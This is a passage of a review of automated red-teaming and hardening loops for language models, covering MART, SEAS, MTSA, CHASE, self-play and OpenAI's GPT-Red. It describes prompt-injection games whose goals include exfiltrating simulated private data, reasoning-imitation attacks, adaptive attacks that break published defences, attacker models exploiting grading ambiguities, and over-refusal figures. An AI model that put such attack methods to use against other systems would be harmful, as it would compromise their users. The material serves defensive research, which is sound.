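People wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, which the researchers sorted by type of harm and style of attack. They used about 1,700 for training and held out the rest for testing. The attacker and the target both started from LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The researchers then trained the attacker on pairs of seeds with the same harm and style, so that it learned to write one when given the other.

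Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker reads attacks that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. The scores determine which examples go into each model's training.

If $s$ is the safety score and $h$ the helpfulness score, the selection rule is

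$$\begin{aligned}
s<\theta &:\ \text{the attack goes into the attacker's training}\\
s>0.8\ \text{and}\ h>0.4 &:\ \text{the answer goes into the target's training}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta$ is the safety score below which an attack counts as successful. The researchers tried several values for the target's two thresholds and found that 0.8 and 0.4 worked best, though others gave similar results.

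The helpfulness threshold guards against over-refusal. In one example, the target curtly refused to write a tweet based on a stereotype. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was not added to the training data. An answer to a question about dodging taxes also scored 0.91 for safety, but it was added because it scored 0.85 for helpfulness by warning that this was illegal and then suggesting legal ways to save money.

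Under this rule, the target trains mostly on attacks it has already handled well. An attack that gets only unsafe answers improves the attacker but gives the target no better answer to learn from. Ge and colleagues partly worked around this. In the first round, they also generated answers from the target with a safety instruction placed before the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each attack, which gave the target more chances to produce a good one.

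### Four rounds of results

The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as violations. The outside prompts come from a public Anthropic dataset.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human prompts | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Outside prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| New attacks written in that round | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

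The rate fell by 16.0, 5.3, 4.3 and 1.1 percentage points in successive rounds on the held-out prompts, and by 11.7, 5.1, 2.7 and 0.4 points on the outside prompts. About 60% of the total fall on each set came in the first round, although the extra safety instruction may have contributed.

Gains measured in percentage points tend to shrink in later rounds because fewer violations are left to remove. Relative to its level before each round, the held-out violation rate fell by 51%, 34%, 42% and 18%. By this measure, the third round did at least as well as the second, and only the fourth was clearly weaker. After the fourth round, there were 8 fewer violations among 752 held-out prompts and 9 fewer among 2,312 outside prompts, which is too small a difference to be sure that the round helped at all.

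New attacks succeeded slightly more often in round two, although the target had improved on both fixed sets. Ge and colleagues do not explain this rise, and they describe the rate as falling on every dataset. The most likely explanation is that the attacker improved faster than the target after training on its first successes. The later fall could mean that the target had begun to improve faster than the attacker, or that the attacker had begun to repeat its attacks.

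### What human raters saw

The same reward model selected the training examples and graded these tests, so the target could have learned to score higher without becoming safer. To check for this, Ge and colleagues had people rate answers from the original target model and the final one.

| Prompts | Reward model, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human prompts | 31.4% → 4.8% | 17.2% → 8.0% |
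| Outside prompts | 26.7% → 6.9% | 12.1% → 4.9% |

On the held-out prompts, violations fell by 85% according to the reward model but by just over half according to people. A judge with constant error rates could not have produced this gap. If its sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ stay the same while the true violation rate falls from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the reported fall is

$$p_1-p_2=(\theta_1-\theta_2)(s-f).$$

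Since $s-f$ is at most 1, the reported fall in percentage points cannot be larger than the true one if the reward model's error rates stay constant. Here the fall was 26.6 points according to the reward model and 9.2 according to human ratings. If the human ratings are right, the reward model's errors must have changed during training. Before the repair it flagged many answers that people accepted, and afterwards it missed some that people rejected.

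The reward model still ranked the unrepaired model, MART and three commercial-grade chatbots of the time in the same order as people did. But people did not rate the versions between the unrepaired model and MART, so the round-by-round figures depend on the reward model alone.

### Why MART stopped after four rounds

By round four, only about 10% of new attacks succeeded, and Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough training data for a fifth round. They suggested that further progress would need outside red teaming, either by people or with other automated methods.

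The rounds could have continued if the attacker had generated more prompts. At a success rate of 10%, an attacker needs about three times as many attempts as at 30% to find the same number of failures. But this attacker learned by imitating earlier prompts, so the extra successes would probably have resembled those the target had already seen. Running out of successful attacks therefore showed the limits of this attacker. The target still had weaknesses, since human raters judged 8.0% of its answers to the held-out prompts to be violations.

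Another automated method might help only briefly. The researchers also tried GCG, which adds a meaningless string to a prompt. It triggered more harmful answers than any other method in the first round but became much less effective after the first repair, probably because the strings are easy to recognise. New human seeds seem more promising, since they can introduce a harm or style that is new to the attacker model.

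### SEAS: the attacker keeps catching up

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the target model directly on attacks that had succeeded against it. In each round, the attacker model read sets of three human-written prompts and wrote five attacks per set. The target answered each attack five times. The 5,000 sets produced 125,000 answers, which the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled as safe or unsafe.

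Both models then learn from preference pairs. Each pair for the target contains a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack, while each pair for the attacker contains a successful and a failed attack generated from the same human prompts. The target was Llama 3 8B without Meta's safety training. Over three rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out prompts fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, then 11.0%, then 7.0%.

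The training method made a large difference. With plain fine-tuning on the same data, the ASR was 67.9% after one round, slightly worse than before, and fell to 32.9% only after the second. A team that stopped after the first round might have concluded that the attacks were useless for training.

The researchers also tested every attacker against every target. The numbers in the names show how many rounds of training each model had received.

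| Attacker | Target 0 | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each repair worked well against the attacker that had supplied the training data. For example, attacker 0's success rate fell from 54.9% to 16.4% after the target trained on its attacks. But the attacker also trained in every round. After training against target 0, attacker 1 succeeded against it 88.2% of the time, and the corresponding rates for the next two rounds were 90.6% and 92.9%. Two rounds of repair had therefore not made the target harder to attack for an attacker that had just trained against it, although the attacker's total training had also grown.

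Target 3 failed on only 7% of the held-out human prompts but on 74% of attempts by attacker 3. Some of that 74% may be errors by the judge, Llama Guard 2, since the attacker was trained to elicit answers that this judge would label unsafe. But the attacks also became more effective against models outside the loop. The ASR against GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, rose from 16% with attacker 0 to 66% with attacker 3. The attacker had evidently learned more than the weaknesses of one target, though errors by the same judge could inflate these figures too.

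SEAS also addresses whether training in rounds helps beyond the extra data it provides, a question that Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment left open. Diao and colleagues trained the original target in a single pass on the data from all three rounds. Its ASR was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the target trained in rounds. This seems to favour rounds, but the single pass also did worse than the first round alone (21.4%), which used only part of the same data. The training settings may have suited small runs better, and answers written by later versions of the target may have been poor training data for the original one.

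### MTSA: rounds of conversation

MART and SEAS used single messages, but people had outperformed automated attackers most clearly in multi-turn conversations. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to hold conversations of up to five turns and to write a short plan before each message. It learned from 100 synthetic conversations, which they chose from 400 for variety.

A reply early in a conversation may look harmless but lead to a harmful one later. The researchers therefore took two possible replies at the same point, continued the conversation from each and scored how it ended. Training minimises

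$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right)-(R-R')\right]^2.$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the target gives them before and after the update. $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards at the end of each conversation, and $\eta$ controls how much the target can change in one update. If the conversation containing $y$ ends with a much higher reward, the target becomes correspondingly more likely to choose $y$.

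The table shows the ASR over three rounds. The target was Zephyr 7B except in the second row. ActorAttack and RedQueen are multi-turn methods from other researchers.

| Attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's final attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| MTSA's final attacker, on Llama 2 7B Chat | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
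| RedQueen | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

Within each row, every version of the target faced the same attack, so a weakening attacker cannot explain the fall. The test of the final attacker used only 200 goals, and the last round's gain in any single row could be due to chance. But all four rows fell in every round, which makes the overall trend more convincing.

Training on single messages helped less in multi-turn conversations. When the researchers trained Zephyr with their own version of MART, the final MTSA attacker still succeeded on 48.5% of goals after three rounds.

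The paper's evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. Its main results show the rate at which Zephyr wrongly refuses harmless prompts falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but the text describes an increase of 5.62%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker is still limited by the manual templates behind its first conversations.

### EvoDefense: repeated attempts at one answer

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses "round" differently, to mean one attempt by a small guard model to rewrite an unsafe request. The guard sits in front of the target, which stays unchanged. When a classifier flags a request, the guard rewrites it as a summary with a list of risks and instructions for responding safely. The target answers this version, and another model scores the answer from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the guard tries again without further training, with its failed attempts as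 context.

The researchers tested four open models against five attack methods. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the attack success rate was 47.3% without the defence, 4.1% after one attempt and 2.1% after two. Further attempts made little difference, and the rate was still about 2.0% after five and ten.

Success rates for some attacks rose again slightly. Against Qwen 7B, one method succeeded 4.4% of the time after two attempts and 6.6% after five. The difference is about 7 requests out of 320, so it may be chance and is not evidence that repeated hardening weakens a model. Other researchers' methods had generated these attacks against the undefended models. When one method could adapt to the defended system, it succeeded between 5.6% and 11.3% of the time.

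In a separate test, closer to a round of hardening, the researchers trained the system further on a new attack method called TAP and then placed it in front of Gemini 3 Flash. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 10.3% to 3.1% for TAP, and from 6.3% to 3.1% and from 8.4% to 5.9% for two other methods. This suggests that repairs can carry over to other attack methods, but the test covered only one update.

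### CHASE: more successes, less harm

A newer loop shows how the choice of measure can reverse the apparent trend. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) alternated attack and repair three times on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0 for refusals and higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. The average score on five attack methods held out of training fell from 0.479 to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over the three rounds.

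Meanwhile, the loop's own attacker got past the target's refusals more often, and its ASR rose from 51% in the first round to 62% and then 76%. But the answers it obtained became much less useful to an attacker, and its average harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A team that tracked only ASR would have concluded that the target was getting weaker, even though its answers were becoming vaguer and less convincing.

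The researchers also repeated the first repair using attacks from only PAIR, a published method. This lowered the harm scores for PAIR by 72% to 87%, but those for TAP by only 9% to 13%. Training on the loop's own attacks lowered the TAP scores by about half, so varied attacks seem to matter as much as the repair method.

The first round alone had serious side effects. The repaired model answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, so a test with only such requests would have missed the over-refusal.

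### Which parts of the pattern recur

The first round brought the largest improvement in all four loops that retrained the target. The CHASE row shows harm scores multiplied by 100, and the other rows show violation or success rates.

| Loop | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 1's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, held-out prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 60% |
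| SEAS, held-out prompts | 62.2 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 7.0 | – | 74% |
| MTSA, final attacker on Zephyr | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 | – | 63% |
| CHASE, outside methods | 47.9 | 27.2 | 16.2 | 11.5 | – | 57% |

The gain from the first round depends partly on how much safety training the model has already had. MART and SEAS deliberately chose targets with little or none, so almost any safety data would have helped. MTSA's first round still reduced the final attacker's success by 37% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already been through Meta's human red teaming. Gains can therefore shrink over successive rounds even when the starting model has some protection, but a developer hardening a well-defended model should expect a smaller gain from the first round. SEAS's results with plain fine-tuning show that a poor training method can delay the gain until the second round.

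Attackers also improved in other loops. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together on tool-use tasks. Both improved, and the attacks also worked on much larger models. According to *DARWIN*, defenders that had finished training in two other loops, including MAGIC, failed more than 92% of the time against DARWIN's evolving attacker.

The direction of change is much more reliable than the exact rates. Nearly all the rates came from automatic judges, and when people checked MART's results, they confirmed an improvement but found it much smaller. Most of the target models were also small and are now old. ReSI, which used newer and mostly larger models, also ran out of acceptable repairs after one to three rounds, although it stopped for different reasons.

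Three or four rounds may be too few to see the attacker model's attacks become less varied, a risk that *DACE* (2026) also describes. In Tava's 12-round experiment, the loss of variety did not meet the study's criterion at round 4 or round 8 in any of the three runs, and in two of them variety rose at first.

By the end, fictional and hypothetical framings accounted for 63% of successful attacks, up from 14% in the first three updates, while requests to present the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. An automatic classifier assigned these labels, so they are only approximate, but a team can keep the same kind of count with little effort. When one style begins to dominate the successes, the team should ask people for new seeds, even if the ASR is still rising.

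## Rounds run as self-play at production scale

In loops such as MART and SEAS, the attacker and the target stay fixed while they produce a batch of results, and they train only after the batch is complete. In self-play, the two models play many short games in which one attacks and the other responds, and reinforcement learning updates both as the results come in. Each model trains against a recent version of its opponent, so attack and repair happen continuously instead of in separate rounds.

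OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. Two smaller studies explain the idea more simply and compare it with training against a fixed opponent.

### A game between populations

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats red teaming as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The method still froze one side while the other trained, but it kept every earlier version of both. Each new attacker trained against a mixture of past defenders and then joined the attacker population, and new defenders trained in the same way against past attackers.

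The aim was a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The researchers measured the distance from it as

$$\text{exploitability}=\sum_i\left[\max_{\sigma_i'}U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\right].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the mixture of models that side $i$ currently uses, $\sigma_{-i}$ is its opponent's mixture, and $U_i$ is side $i$'s average score. Each bracket is the most one side could gain by switching to its best reply, so the sum is zero at equilibrium. The sum fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations.

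Each game was a conversation of three exchanges. The opening prompt came from a human-written dataset, and the attacker wrote the other two. Harmful answers to the opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, while the attacker's success rate in the later exchanges settled at about 10%. The attacker had also improved. Against the untrained defender, the final attacker succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the first.

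Models trained against a single fixed opponent did well against that opponent and badly against others. Positive scores meant harmful answers. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged −9.65 against it, but +7.43 against an attacker from the game. An attacker trained against one fixed defender averaged +10.02 against it, but −6.90 against a defender from the game. Training against a fixed defender can also make attacks very repetitive. In one example from Ma and colleagues, 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and another 23.1% about killing.

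The models had only 3 billion parameters, and the same toxicity model supplied the rewards and judged the results. MART's human ratings showed how much this overlap can exaggerate progress. Because no one can search every possible attack, low exploitability here shows only that the training method could not find a much better reply.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes continuous training in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a seed prompt as an attack, then answers it as the defender. It reasons privately in each role, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan.

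Half of the 26,000 seeds were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The attacker had to make these look dangerous without changing what they asked for. A judge model labelled whether each rewritten prompt was harmful and whether the answer was harmful or a refusal, with a separate label for each. The defender earned rewards for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker could therefore win by provoking a needless refusal as well as by obtaining a harmful answer, so refusing everything was a losing strategy for the defender.

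The researchers also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Suppose a refusal always scores 0, a harmful answer scores less and a safe, helpful answer scores more. Then at equilibrium, no prompt gives the defender an average score below 0. The defender can average 0 by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium, $V$, is at least 0. If some prompt produced an average below 0, the attacker could push the defender's average below $V$ by always sending that prompt, but at equilibrium the attacker cannot lower the average any further.

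This is a good reason to train both sides, but it does not guarantee that any real model will be safe, because the proof assumes the reward model's scores are correct and actual training stops well short of equilibrium. The table shows the method's results with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that already had safety training. The comparison model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general quality.

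| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench with jailbreaks | ASR, DAN jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Win rate in general conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, which was also the source of the training seeds. On DAN, a set of older role-play jailbreaks, it did no better than defender-only training. Without the extra conversations, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak ASR further, to 27.2%, but the win rate in general conversation dropped to 21.0%.

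The gains carried over only weakly to longer conversations. X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack that ReSI's researchers also used, succeeded on 76% to 88% of goals against the three Qwen models before self-play and 62% to 80% afterward. Over-refusal depended on the starting model. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed became much safer, but the share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

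Self-play benefited the attacker more clearly. When an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, according to a GPT-4o classifier with a list of 35 tactics. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The attacker trained alone used the equivalent of 1.9 equally common tactics, compared with 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

This kind of self-play does not need a large laboratory. A full run on Llama 3.1 8B took about three and a half hours, the same time as the defender-only version with the same extra conversations.

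### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red uses the same principle with far more computing power and more realistic tasks. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and spent roughly as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 production models. Unlike the single model in the smaller study, GPT-Red is separate from the defenders. This costs more but lets OpenAI keep an expert attacker in-house and release only models that have learned to resist it.

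Most games come from ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. OpenAI interrupts the task at one point and lets GPT-Red change what the defender reads there. Here is how one game works, using the harmless exercise goal from the earlier recipe example:

1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and one of several defenders. In this case, a user wants a summary of recipes from the web.
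2. The system chooses where GPT-Red may write and what it should achieve. Here it may edit one search result, and the goal is to get exercise advice into the summary. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original search result.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It can also write a program to test many variations. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final attack, and only this one counts.
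4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules, such as a length limit or the normal format of a search result. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the summary contains the advice. The defender earns one for ignoring the planted text and completing the user's task.
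7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The real goals are more serious, such as copying simulated private data to an outside server or deleting a folder.

GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but never a file that the defender has good reason to obey. This limit is essential because an attacker that could edit the user's own instructions would win easily, and a defender trained to resist it would learn to disobey the user.

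The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. If an attack only confuses the defender, the summary may contain neither the recipes nor the exercise advice, and neither side succeeds. This reward structure also discourages the defender from ignoring everything it finds on the web to be safe, because it would then fail the user's task.

Jailbreak games need a different kind of score, which a judge assigns by comparing the defender's answer with the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score while the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI had to block some shortcuts. In one, the attacker writes the forbidden content itself and asks for a translation, which produces a harmful-looking answer that tells the attacker nothing new.

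In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist the current style of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system's instructions early on, and only later wrote text imitating the defender's own reasoning.

### Why one defender was not enough

OpenAI first tried self-play with a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward doesn't include novelty, so the attacker could keep repeating whatever attack beat its only opponent.

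When an attacker faces several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, its favourite attack sometimes fails. It then does better if it uses its early queries to find the current defender's weaknesses. The failed replays between nine fixed models, described earlier, are evidence that an attacker trained this way did tailor its attacks. Ma and colleagues had used populations for a similar reason.

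A learning defender should also discourage repetition, and in the smaller self-play study one defender was enough to keep attacks fairly varied. This may be compatible with OpenAI's finding, because the smaller study gave the attacker a different seed for every attack and rewarded it for preserving the seed's meaning, while OpenAI's much longer training gave the attacker more time to become repetitive. Tava's experiments fit this explanation, since a learning defender slowed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

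OpenAI published no measurements comparing the variety of attacks with one defender and with several, so the size of the benefit is unknown. One attack can still dominate if all the defenders share a weakness. The attack that imitates a model's reasoning worked on a wide range of models, so an attacker could have kept using it against most opponents.

### Results for successive GPT models

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI had hardened earlier models the same way, using weaker predecessors of GPT-Red. Production hardening therefore still happens in rounds, one per model, and self-play is part of training the attacker.

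The table shows the share of attacks that successive models resisted. The first two rows cover known attacks and come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The last two cover new attacks by GPT-Red, and their GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A direct attack comes from a user trying to override the system's instructions, while an indirect attack arrives in outside content. Where OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-5.6, the figure is for Sol, the flagship.

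| Attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, through connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | – |
| Known, through search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% | – |
| Imitated reasoning | 5.2% | – | – | 95.9% | – |
| GPT-Red, indirect | – | – | – | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| GPT-Red, direct | – | – | – | about 99.95% | 99.99% |

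The third row shows the largest change. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning almost always worked on GPT-5.1 and rarely worked on GPT-5.6. The attacker had specialised in these attacks, so the row shows how thoroughly OpenAI repaired one known weakness.

The indirect test uses scenarios from the 2025 contest, which OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the two smaller versions, Terra and Luna.

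OpenAI divides successful attacks by queries to the defender, so GPT-Red's unsuccessful drafts lower these rates. If every query had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 15 queries would produce at least one success 44% of the time. The 3.77% rate also isn't directly comparable to GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because OpenAI announced the 84% as a share of scenarios.

The lower range given earlier for GPT-5.6, from just over 50% to 89% of attacks resisted, comes from tests that OpenAI made harder than the training. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left one dataset from each type of task out of the training, along with all of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6's training therefore carried over to new situations, but much less completely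 than the figures near 100% might suggest.

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra failed on 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, found a smaller improvement using 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 prompt-injection contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

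The improvement was only about threefold, and allowing 15 attempts does not explain why it was so small. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, still only a factor of 3.5. Astra's safeguards were on in this test, but OpenAI does not say whether Sol's were, so the model itself may have improved by less.

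Gray Swan's result for Sol shows that many attacks in this newer collection, which also covered coding and computer use, worked on GPT-5.6, even though it had resisted the human attacks from the 2025 contest.

### How much of this comes from self-play?

OpenAI's best evidence about the cause comes from a smaller controlled experiment. It trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model instructed to attack, a fixed model that could also query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection.

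That comparison isolates the effect of the attacker, which the results for successive GPT models cannot do because OpenAI also changed other parts of their training between releases. OpenAI attributes Astra's better general alignment partly to changes in its initial training data and in how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. Some of these changes could also have made the model better at recognising planted instructions.

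It is also unclear when OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training. Its paper says they were first used for GPT-5.2, but its announcement says GPT-5.3. Resistance to known attacks through connected services rose from 64.9% to 97.1% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the announcement is right, attacks from self-play did not contribute to that improvement.

Most of the tests also came from the same source as the training data. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 on six sets of direct attacks, five of which came from GPT-Red or related attackers. The sixth was Tensor Trust, a public dataset of people's attempts to get past a model guarding a password. GPT-5.6 did better on that set too, so the gains were not confined to OpenAI's own attackers, but one outside dataset is limited evidence.

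In SEAS, the repaired target resisted the attacker that had supplied its training data, but not an attacker later trained against the repaired target. GPT-Red's result against GPT-5.6 resembles the first case because GPT-Red had supplied training attacks but had not trained against GPT-5.6. The cases differ in that GPT-Red could still adapt by querying the model. A stronger test would be to train a new version of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate.

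The figures for Astra have the same problem. OpenAI used its existing GPT-Red tests, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.6 fair, but an attacker that succeeds on only 0.21% of queries is too weak to measure much further progress. OpenAI describes the direct test, where Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks, as saturated.

The clearest evidence that the gains were specific comes from jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had trained less. In a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, even though it was much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI called these results directional because it was still revising the test.

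Astra did better than earlier models on multi-turn jailbreaks. The attackers in that test were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used for training, so the improvement is evidence of broader robustness. In a separate test with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Both tests were run without the classifiers and other safeguards that normally surround the model. OpenAI had also introduced new training techniques for robustness, so it is unclear how much self-play contributed.

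The gains do not seem to come from over-refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that it did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests, though the announcement gives no figures. For Astra, OpenAI reports safer handling of harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones.

### What people still do

GPT-Red writes and tests attacks on its own, but people still choose the tasks, the harmful goals and the places where an attacker could realistically write. They also have to check that attacks scored as successful are real. In one direct-injection game, the system's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. Training a defender on this result could teach it to refuse Chinese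 speakers. OpenAI later revised the grading to remove ambiguities. More self-play would not have removed them, because the attacker was being rewarded for exploiting them.

People can still add their own ideas to the loop directly. OpenAI found that GPT-Red responds well to a few example attacks or a general description of a strategy. A tester who notices a new type of weakness can therefore give it to GPT-Red as a seed and have the model generate variations, as in the first workflow.

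Outside testers remain useful even when the automated search is very large. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also employed expert testers and invited outside groups to look for gaps.

In late 2026, one such group, the biological-risk organisation SecureBio, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the surrounding biological classifiers switched off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

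## How hardened models fare against attackers who adapt

GPT-Red generated the attacks used to harden GPT-5.6, and its attacks on the hardened model succeeded less than 4% of the time. Attackers from outside the training loop can do much better. In the ReSI study, the adaptive multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded on 57% of goals against GPT-5.6-Luna. The two figures measure different weaknesses, prompt injection and jailbreaks respectively, but the first alone would make the model seem much safer than it is.

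### Twelve defences against a stronger attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks run on small budgets.

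Nasr and colleagues instead used an automated attacker that revised its attempts based on how the defended system responded. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for 11 of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | ASR of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | over 95% |
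| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate model | over 90% each |
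| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attacker got the model behind it to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

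In the 2024 comparison of human and automated attacks, where Circuit Breakers is labelled RR, six automated methods together beat it on only 8.3% of requests. The attacker that succeeded on 100% of requests in 2025 was trained with reinforcement learning and used requests from the same benchmark. The judging and the number of tries differed, but the automated tests of 2024 clearly missed most of the model's weaknesses.

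The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain these results. The attackers did have generous conditions. The reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five tries for each goal, and the attacker facing the filters could see their confidence scores, which an outsider often can't. Nasr and colleagues say they tested whether a defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard it was. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster provides no real security.

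The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to plant instructions for an AI agent. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and shorter attacks earned more points. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, people succeeded in every case and the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares the best result of a large crowd with one search program, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant outperformed the program.

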